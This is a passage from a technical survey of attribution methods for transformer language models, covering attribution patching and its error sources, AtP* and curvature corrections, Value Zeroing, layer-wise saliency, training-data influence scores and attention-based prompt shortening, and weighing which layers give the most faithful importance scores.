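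Exact patching requires a separate forward pass for every replaced vector. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is the vector in the run that receives the patch and $a'$ is its replacement, the true effect and the estimate are

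$$\Delta=F(a')-F(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_aF(a).$$

The estimate treats the rest of the network as a straight-line function, with the slope that it has at $a$.

At the embeddings, this formula is closely related to the standard first-layer scores. If $a'$ is zero, $\hat\Delta$ is gradient times input with the sign reversed. If the two prompts differ in only one token, integrated gradients along the path between them gives that token the exact effect of the patch, by completeness. The gradient norm only limits how large the estimate can be, so "river" can have a high gradient norm even if replacing it with "savings" has very little effect.

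Attribution patching is often unnecessary for embeddings, because a researcher can directly test one substitute for each token in a 50-token prompt with 50 forward passes. It is more useful for long prompts, many substitutes, or smaller parts of the model such as heads and neurons.

### Why the estimates go wrong

Nanda found attribution patching reasonably accurate for small parts of the computation, such as the output of one attention head, but poor for whole residual-stream vectors. Replacing a whole vector is usually a much larger change than replacing one head's output. Replacing a word in the input changes its whole embedding, which affects every block.

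A simple function shows why size matters. If $F(a)=a^2$, moving from $a=1$ to $a'=3$ raises the output by 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a rise of only $2\times2=4$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error in general as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\,\delta+\text{remainder},$$

where $\delta=a'-a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slope changes. In the example, $H$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 2, so the first term is 4, exactly the missing amount.

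Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and very little from the component's own nonlinearity. Across three groups of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two measurements were almost uncorrelated.

This suggests that early hidden states should be the hardest to estimate, since they have the most blocks after them. But Zhang and Wang looked at the attention heads with the largest effects in Pythia-410M, on a task like Nanda's, and found that the predicted errors were concentrated in layers 11 to 15. These layers are in the middle of the network and contain the heads that perform the task. The number of remaining blocks is therefore not a reliable guide to the error. However, an early head changes the residual stream only slightly, so accurate estimates for early heads don't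 show that estimates for whole early hidden states are accurate.

**Normalisation** distorts the linear estimate when one embedding replaces another. Suppose the embedding $(1,0)$ is replaced by $(0,1)$, and the model rescales every vector to length 1. The true result is $(0,1)$. But at $(1,0)$, shrinking the first entry has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient for that entry is zero. The linear estimate is therefore $(1,1)$, which correctly adds the new token's direction but does not remove the old one.

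Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They replaced the changing divisor in each normalisation step with a constant and fine-tuned the model to work with that change. They compared exact and estimated patches of the residual stream before every block, using 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type. A control model received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

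Removing normalisation did not improve the estimates. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Other nonlinearities must therefore account for much of the error, at least in the modified model. The result doesn't prove that normalisation is harmless in the original model, because fine-tuning may have changed how the other parts behave. The prompts also swap one name for another, and replacing a word with an unrelated one might cause larger rescaling errors.

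**Attention saturation** is another source of error. When an attention weight is close to 1 or 0, a small change in the score before the softmax barely affects it, but a large change can move it to the other extreme. With only two positions to attend to, a score difference of 6 gives the higher-scoring one a weight of 0.998. If a patch changes the difference to −6, that weight falls by 0.995, whereas extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.03.

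Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the importance of connections between components. Its estimates were on average about twice the true effects and correlated only weakly with them ($R^2$ = 0.27). In the case with the largest estimate, the output changed quickly at the start of the path between the two runs and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

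### What the newer methods correct

Kramár and colleagues developed an improved version, AtP\*, which makes two corrections. For a patched query or key, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$\hat\Delta=(\alpha_{\text{patched}}-\alpha)\cdot\nabla_{\alpha}F,$$

where $\alpha$ is the vector of attention weights. In the example with two positions, the first factor would correctly include the fall of 0.995. Making this correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

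The other correction is for direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is only 0.1, and a researcher might wrongly ignore the neuron. AtP\* runs one backward pass per layer, each with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the large direct effect.

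Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that ordinary attribution patching identified important components with less compute than every alternative they tried except AtP\*, which was usually better still. They tested neurons and parts of attention heads, not whole hidden states. The softmax correction in AtP\* covers only the attention step that immediately uses the patched query or key. Replacing an embedding can change the attention weights in every block, so correcting the first softmax would leave the later ones uncorrected.

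Zhang and Wang instead estimate the curvature of the whole remaining network. Their method differentiates $\nabla_aF\cdot\delta$ to get $H\delta$. This requires one extra backward pass and avoids computing the full matrix $H$. For large changes, the method splits the path into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

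| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, where the altered version replaces a token with a random one, even five steps left most of the error. Random replacements are common in tests of token importance, so this correction may not make first-layer gradients accurate in those tests.

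Zhang and Wang also provide a warning score, $|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, which compares the curvature term with the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for choosing which to reject.

Taking the gradient at a different point can also help. In the example with $a^2$, the slope halfway between 1 and 3 is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct value, 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients come close to the effect of patching the whole hidden state at the position where the model produces its answer. This is encouraging for embeddings, but an input token usually has more computation after it than the answer position does.

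*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. The errors can be very uneven, and in one GPT-2 example four components accounted for 80% of the total error. For a first-layer score, the equivalent would be to measure the exact effect of replacing a few tokens, especially those near the top of the ranking.

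### Removing a value but keeping the attention pattern

When a researcher zeroes an input token, its query and key change as well as its value, so attention to the other tokens also changes. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces Value Zeroing to avoid this. It sets only token $j$'s value vectors to zero in one layer, keeps every attention weight, and compares the resulting hidden state at position $i$ with the original:

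$$C_{i,j}=\text{cosine distance}\left(\tilde x_i^{\,\neg j},\tilde x_i\right).$$

For example, suppose a head gives "river" and "bank" weights of 0.5 each, and their values are the single numbers 4 and 2. The head's output is 3. Value Zeroing sets the value of "river" to 0, which removes its contribution of 2 and leaves 1. If "river" disappeared and all the attention went to "bank", the output would be 2. Value Zeroing therefore measures what the head copied from "river" under the original attention pattern, including how the rest of the block used it, but not how "river" drew attention away from "bank".

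Holding the attention weights fixed may not lose much of an intervention's effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen. But that figure may not apply to the first block, and it describes the effect on the output, whereas Value Zeroing measures a change in one hidden state.

The main tests of Value Zeroing used BERT and sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". Value Zeroing gave these cue words more weight than the other measures of context mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

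In a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight at layers 4 and 9. At the same two layers, a separate classifier became noticeably better at using the masked word's hidden state to tell singular from plural. Much of the useful information therefore seems to reach the masked word well after the first block, so a first-block score would miss it.

Gradient scores showed the opposite pattern, with cue words standing out only in the early layers. In the fine-tuned model, the weight that gradient times input gave the cue words correlated at −0.99 with the classifier's performance across layers, compared with 0.64 for Value Zeroing. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

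However, we should expect this pattern from a gradient score that works correctly. In the early layers, the information that the subject is plural is still at "pictures", so changing the hidden state there would affect the answer. Once the masked word has received the information, the hidden state at "pictures" matters less. Value Zeroing measures how much the masked word takes from "pictures" in a given layer, while the gradient measures how much the final answer still depends on the hidden state at "pictures". The negative correlation is a good reason not to use gradients to find where mixing happens, but it doesn't show that the early gradient scores are wrong.

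Comparing the scores with the effects of removing input tokens provides more direct evidence. Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with these effects in ordinary BERT and 0.31 in fine-tuned BERT. These correlations were the highest of any method compared, but they are still low.

### When patching and first-layer scores disagree

A fair comparison must use the same output, position and depth for both the patch and the score. Suppose "bank" has a high gradient norm in "The river bank was". Patching in its embedding from "The savings bank was" has no effect because the two embeddings are identical, so the result doesn't contradict the gradient norm. A better test would replace "bank" with several other nouns and compare the average size of the effects with the gradient norm.

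An embedding score that predicts these effects across many tokens and sentences is a good measure of how much the choice of token matters in context. To show that it also follows changes in context, we would have to find that the score for the same token rises and falls with the effect of replacing it from one context to another. Here too, the comparison should use similar nouns, not a mixture of nouns and function words.

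A score computed after the first block might match the effect of patching the hidden state at "bank" but not the effect of replacing the word "bank". The score is then accurate for the position, and the two effects probably differ because the hidden state also contains information from the context.

When a gradient score and an exact patch disagree, attribution patching with the same replacement can help explain why. Suppose replacing "river" with "savings" lowers the output by 3. If attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.2, the linear approximation has failed. If it predicts a fall of about 3 but "river" has a low score, the approximation is fine and the score must be measuring something else. For example, gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking the vector for "river" to zero, which may be quite different from the effect of replacing it with the vector for "savings".

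An early-only score, such as a first-block attention weight, might also fail to match patching results. The mismatch could mean either that the first block copied the wrong information or that later blocks did not use what it copied. Patching the output of the first attention step would help distinguish these explanations, because it tests whether the rest of the network uses what that step added.

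### Random and adversarial masks

Researchers often remove many internal parts at once, and the result can depend on how they choose them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces and looked for the few that the model needs on each input. If the other pieces are unnecessary, removing any combination of them, completely or partly, should not change the output.

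There are far too many combinations to test them all. An earlier method removed random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage, a method they call adversarial ablation. They argue that good results under random removal aren't enough to show that an explanation matches how the model works.

For example, suppose ten heads in the first block all copy information about "river", and the prediction fails only if all ten are missing. Removing one head at a time would suggest that none matters. If a researcher removes each head with probability one half, all ten are missing in only one of every 1,024 trials, so the average damage is tiny. Removing the whole attention step, or searching for the worst combination, makes the prediction fail. A high first-block score for "river" would therefore look right only under the last two tests.

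Adversarial removal can also exaggerate importance. If one head adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, their effects cancel. A search for the most damaging combination would remove only one of them and change the output by 5. Removing the whole first-block attention step, preferably by replacing its output with one from another real prompt, is a better test of whether the prediction needs that step as a whole.

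## Are scores from later layers better measures of importance?

A researcher can calculate most attribution scores at any layer. In "The river bank was", a score at the embedding of "river" clearly belongs to that word, but the model hasn't yet run any of its blocks. A score after the tenth block is closer to the prediction, but by then the hidden state at "river" or "bank" also contains information from other tokens. In the last part of a decoder, even an accurate score may reveal little about the earlier words, since Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that replacing those words' hidden states at that stage often had no effect on the answer.

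Scores from later layers can show where a model has stored information, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the token itself matters. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a small classifier on each layer of BERT and scored each hidden state by its contribution to that classifier's answer. When the classifier estimated the length of a sentence, the highest scores in the upper layers went to the full stop and to the separator token that BERT adds at the end. These tokens scored highly because their hidden states still contained information about position, which other common tokens had mostly lost.

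BERT's tokenizer uses the same token for the "s" that ends a plural noun and the "s" that ends a present-tense verb. After the first few layers, the hidden states for the two uses formed separate clusters. A score from a later layer can therefore describe a vector that already contains this distinction, which the embedding lacks. However, these scores explain the added classifiers' predictions rather than BERT's own.

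### Adding noise after each layer

Two older studies compared layers in models trained to classify text. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, added noise to BERT's hidden states and looked for the positions that the model could least afford to lose. For one text at a time, they replaced the hidden states $X$ after a chosen layer with

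$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\varepsilon ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and variance as $X$. Where $\mu$ is 1, the original value passes through, and where $\mu$ is 0, only noise does. They then adjusted $\mu$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid X)\,\|\,Q(T)\big).$$

The first term is the model's prediction error. The second is an upper bound on how much information $T$ keeps about $X$, where $Q$ is the distribution of pure noise. A token's score is the information kept at its position.

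The score also depends on how unusual a hidden state is. If an entry lies $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the information kept is

$$-\ln(1-\mu)+\tfrac12\left[(1-\mu)^2+\mu^2z^2-1\right].$$

With $\mu=0.5$, this is 0.44 for $z=1$ and 1.44 for $z=3$, so an extreme entry scores higher even with the same amount of noise.

Jiang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring 11% of tokens from the text. When the scores came from noise added after layer 9, the probability of the right class fell by 0.229 on IMDb film reviews, compared with 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.011 for random removal. On AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, integrated gradients did slightly better, with a drop of 0.036 compared with 0.029 for the layer 9 scores.

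In a comparison of layers on 1,000 IMDb reviews, the best scores came from layers 1, 8 and 9. The researchers suggest that tokens are still distinct after layer 1, so the score there probably captures the sentiment of individual words. For layers 8 and 9, they cite earlier work in which stopping BERT at that depth reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the hidden states already contain most of what the classifier needs.

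Film reviews are an easy case for a layer-1 score, because a word such as "awful" is negative in most sentences. A later layer might do better in the same test on phrases like "not bad". But scores don't always improve with depth. BERT's classifier reads only the start token after the last block, so a score computed there would assign all the importance to that token, just as it would to the last position in a decoder.

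### Turning later hidden states back into words

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, tried to solve the problem of mixed hidden states directly. They worked with RoBERTa, which was pre-trained to fill in masked words and so has an output layer that turns a hidden state into probabilities for words. They first calculated gradient times hidden state, $a_j$, at each position $j$ of a chosen layer. They then divided each position's credit among the words of the text:

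$$s_w=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j D_{wj}\,a_j\Big),$$

where $D_{wj}$ is the probability that the output layer gives to word $w$ at position $j$. For example, if the position of "bank" has a credit of 10, and the output layer gives "bank" a probability of 0.7 and "river" 0.2, then "bank" gets 7 and "river" gets 2.

This division is questionable because the output layer was trained to predict which word belongs at a position, not to identify which words contributed to the vector there. It could assign "bank" a probability near 1 even if most of the useful information at that position came from "river".

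Hou and Castanon ran a deletion test and a retention test, which they call hiding and revealing. The table gives areas under the accuracy curves, so lower is better for hiding and higher is better for revealing.

| Score | SST-2 hiding | SST-2 revealing | AG News hiding | AG News revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.841 | 0.829 |
| Gradient times input at the embeddings | 0.713 | 0.797 | 0.804 | 0.853 |
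| Decoded score, layer 7 (SST-2) or 6 (AG News) | 0.609 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.661 | 0.897 |
| Shapley sampling | – | – | 0.567 | 0.905 |

Shapley sampling adds tokens in many random orders and averages each token's effect on the prediction, so it needs many runs of the model.

The middle layers clearly beat the embeddings in this comparison, but several features of the test favour them. Hou and Castanon highlighted the best of twelve layers on the same texts they used to compare methods. The later scores also use the decoding step, which the embedding score does not, so the gain could come from either that step or the later layer. On SST-2, the integrated gradients scores came from a larger version of RoBERTa, which may respond differently to missing words.

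With a plain gradient score instead of gradient times input, middle layers had a much smaller advantage over the embeddings on AG News. Layer 6 scored 0.891 for revealing, compared with 0.883 for the embeddings, while layers 5 and 7 did worse than the embeddings, at 0.866 and 0.847.

Their other test was token overlap. For each class, they added up each token's scores over all texts, gave extra weight to words that are rare in ordinary language, and counted how many of the top tokens appeared in more than one class. The top 50 tokens for world news and for sport had 20 in common under Shapley sampling, including "Reuters" and "yesterday", and none under the layer-6 score.

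Low overlap makes an explanation easier to read but not more accurate. A classifier may use "not" for both favourable and unfavourable reviews, and an accurate score would then rank it highly in both classes. The test favours scores that follow token identity, because it rewards highlighting words that point to one class in every sentence. Shapley sampling did best at hiding despite its high overlap. Hou and Castanon suggest this may be because it removes structurally important words and leaves text unlike the training data.

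### Tracing predictions to training examples

A separate dispute about first and last layers concerns scores that rank training examples rather than prompt tokens. These scores estimate which examples led the model to make a given prediction. The dispute is relevant here because one of the scores uses the gradient at the embeddings.

A method called TracIn multiplies the gradient of the loss on a training example $x$ by the gradient of the loss on a test example $x'$. A positive product means that a training step on $x$ would also reduce the error on $x'$. Large models have too many weights to do this conveniently for all of them, so researchers often used only the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, recommended the table of word embeddings instead. Leaving out learning rates and the sum over training checkpoints, their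 score is

$$I(x,x')=\sum_{w\,\in\,x\cap x'}\frac{\partial\ell(x)}{\partial\Theta_w}\cdot\frac{\partial\ell(x')}{\partial\Theta_w},$$

where $\Theta_w$ is the row of the table for word $w$. The sum covers only shared words because a text gives a zero gradient to the row of any word it doesn't contain. "The river bank was steep" and "The savings bank was closed" can therefore influence each other through "the", "bank" and "was", but not through "river" or "savings".

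The score still depends on context, since each gradient passes through the whole network. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which a model reads pairs of sentences containing "not" and judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. The gradient norm for "not" was similar in every pair. But the product of the gradients was 0.34 for two pairs that had the same label and used "not" as an ordinary negation, and −0.05 when one of the two pairs used "not only" instead. The example covers only a few invented sentences, but it suggests that the direction of an embedding gradient can reflect how a sentence uses a word even when the gradient's norm does not.

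Yeh and colleagues attribute the weakness of later layers to cancellation. If one training example pushes a weight up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1, the weight doesn't move, but each example still appears to have a large influence through it. They measure cancellation by dividing the total length of the individual pushes by the distance the weights moved. In a small convolutional network, this ratio was 1,863 for the embeddings and 2,966 for the last layer.

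They tested the scores by removing the training examples that most supported a prediction (10 to 100, or 20 to 5,000 on MultiNLI), retraining the model, and measuring the change in the probability of the correct class. For BERT on a set of toxic and non-toxic comments, the average change was −0.100 with the embedding score and −0.013 with the last-layer version of TracIn. On MultiNLI, the average change was −0.198 with a variant that kept only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text, and 0.006 with the last layer.

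Shared vocabulary explains part of this success. A simpler score based on overlapping words, with more weight on rare ones, reached −0.067 on the comments but only −0.004 on MultiNLI, where a single negation can reverse the answer. The context in the gradients therefore seems to matter on MultiNLI.

The embedding score also worked, but more weakly, when the candidates were the training comments with the least word overlap. The average change was −0.018, compared with −0.006 for the last layer. Most of that effect depended on tokens found in nearly every text, such as the start and end markers. Yeh and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training for this test. When they let the embeddings train as usual, removing the examples any method chose made no difference.

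However, Yeh and colleagues compared all the layers only in the convolutional network. For BERT and RoBERTa, they compared the embeddings with last-layer methods, so their results don't show that the embeddings are better than the middle layers.

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the layers in between. They added noise to the training data for eight language-understanding tasks and trained four models. They scored the training examples separately with the embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head, then removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores, retrained and measured accuracy. They repeated each setup with ten random seeds.

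| Model | Most successful scores (layers numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 24 layers | DataInf at layers 18–23 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, 16 layers | none better than random removal |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 28 layers | cosine similarity at layers 7–13, DataInf at layers 0–13 |
| Mistral 7B, 32 layers | DataInf at layers 8–15, closely followed by layers 0–7 |

DataInf is a version of the influence score that accounts for curvature. TracIn did best at the embeddings in RoBERTa-large, which agrees with Yeh and colleagues, but it did best at the first group of attention layers in Mistral.

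Vitel and Chhabra also found that cancellation was lowest at the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues had reported. But the amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering. They prove that a weight with extreme cancellation can even help. In the example of the two opposite pushes, suppose the first training example is correct, the second is mislabelled, and a validation example pushes the weight up by 1. The weight never moved during training, but the products are 1 and −1, which perfectly separate the good example from the bad one.

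This is good evidence against using cancellation to choose a layer. The case for the middle layers is weaker, because the ranking also depends on how researchers combine the scores. Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting system in which each validation example votes for the training examples that seem least helpful to it. In Mistral, this moved TracIn at the classification head from twelfth place to a tie for first.

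The two studies also had different goals, and a layer could be good for one and poor for the other. Yeh and colleagues looked for the training examples behind one prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra looked for those that made the model worse overall. Neither result shows which layer to use for scoring the tokens of a prompt, which involves no sum over training examples whose terms could cancel.

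### Shortening prompts

Prompt shortening allows a more direct comparison because it ranks prompt tokens and has a practical measure of success. In *Discovering the Gems in Early Layers*, Shi, Ming and colleagues (2024) run a long prompt through a model only up to a chosen layer. At that layer, they compare the last token's query with every earlier token's key, sum the results over all heads, and keep the tokens with the highest totals. The full model then answers from those tokens alone.

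Despite the paper's title, the "early" layer it uses is layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the other two models tested, which have 40 and 32 layers, it is layer 19. The table shows Llama's results on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, for different choices of layer. Each run kept 1,024 tokens, an average of 8% of the text.

| Layer used to choose tokens | LongBench average | Passage retrieval |
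|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.50 | 23.01 |
| 7 | 27.47 | 50.69 |
| 12 | 28.03 | 43.06 |
| 13 | 34.50 | 92.22 |
| 19 | 34.12 | 94.84 |
| 25 | 33.94 | 90.59 |
| 31 | 30.04 | 58.80 |
| Full text | 36.72 | 97.73 |

Layer 1 performed worst, and results improved sharply between layers 12 and 13. With 4,096 tokens, or 32% of the text, layer 13 reached an average of 36.09, close to the result for the full text. Shi and colleagues don't report results for randomly selected tokens, so it is unclear whether layer 1 was any better than chance.

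First-block attention has a basic limitation for this task. The query of the last token comes from that token's embedding alone, so it contains nothing about the question that precedes it. If two prompts have the same document and both end with "Answer:", the first block will give each document token the same raw score whatever the question was, apart from the effect of position. Only later can the last position contain enough of the question to look for relevant passages. (The layer called 1 in the table may be the second block, if the numbering starts at 0, but even there the last position has had only one chance to gather information.)

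The attention patterns of early layers may add to the problem. *LayerCake* (2025) examined one factual prompt for which early layers attended mainly to punctuation and the start token, while middle layers attended more to words for concepts.

More recent methods still use layers beyond the first block to select text. *LongAttnComp* (2026) uses the first 13 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and adds a trained attention layer to choose the text. *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill* (2026) takes each token's highest attention weight across all the layers and heads of a smaller model. *Sentinel* (2025) trains a classifier on attention weights to choose sentences. Its result was 1.40 points better with all 24 layers of a small model than with the last layer alone, but that comparison did not include the first layer alone.

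The model that scores the tokens can also be different from the model that answers. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) scores each token with a small BERT model and sends the highest-scoring ones to a larger model. One of its two scoring methods is GlobEnc, the decomposition by Modarressi and colleagues that combines all of BERT's layers. The table shows accuracy with the top half of tokens by GlobEnc score.

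| Task and answering model | Full prompt | Highest-scoring half | Random half | Lowest-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, o3-mini | 95.7% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| Question answering, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0% | 82.7% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| Mathematical problems, o3-mini | 96.1% | 33.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The scores contain useful information, since keeping the highest-scoring half of the tokens beats keeping a random half on every task. But a random half still gives 88.6% accuracy on sentiment, so high accuracy after shortening is weak evidence that the scores are good. Raiyan and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the test questions in training, but acknowledge other possible explanations, such as clues in the remaining words.

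Mathematical problems are much less forgiving. Even with 80% of the tokens, o3-mini's accuracy fell to 72.4%. LLMLingua-2, a compressor trained specifically to decide which tokens to keep, reached 92.0% at the same rate. Raiyan and colleagues explain why removing many low-scoring tokens can be risky with a bound on the harm from deleting a set $D$ of $q$ tokens:

$$\text{harm}(D)\le C\sum_{i\in D}s_i+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1).$$

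The first term assumes that each token's score $s_i$, multiplied by a constant $C$, is at least as large as the harm from deleting that token alone. The second term allows for tokens that matter together, and $\gamma$ is the largest extra harm from deleting any pair. In "The muddy river bank was", deleting either "muddy" or "river" might do no harm, while deleting both reduces the output by 1. With scores of zero and $\gamma=1$, the bound for deleting both is exactly 1. Raiyan and colleagues didn't check whether BERT's scores meet the first assumption for the larger models, so the bound explains the risk but can't be used to choose a safe number of deletions.

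### Choosing a layer

The embeddings are the safest place to start when ranking the words of a prompt by their effect on a prediction. Each score there belongs to a known word, and the gradient accounts for everything that later blocks do with that word. A middle layer may give a better ranking in a classifier such as RoBERTa, but the researcher should choose the layer on one set of texts and test it on another.

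Attention from the middle layers is much better than attention from the early layers for selecting passages that answer a question. In Llama 3.1 8B, layers 13 to 25 all worked well, but the right range has to be found separately for each model. Later layers are also better for studying what information the model has gathered at a position.

Gradients at the embeddings are a reasonable way to trace a single prediction to training examples when the texts share informative words. The early and middle attention layers are worth trying first for finding mislabelled examples in models like Mistral and Qwen, with random removal as a control.

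No one has yet made the comparison that would settle most of the question for prompt tokens. It would involve calculating the same score at every layer of a current decoder, with the same rule for assigning credit to words, and comparing each layer's ranking with the effects of replacing those words.
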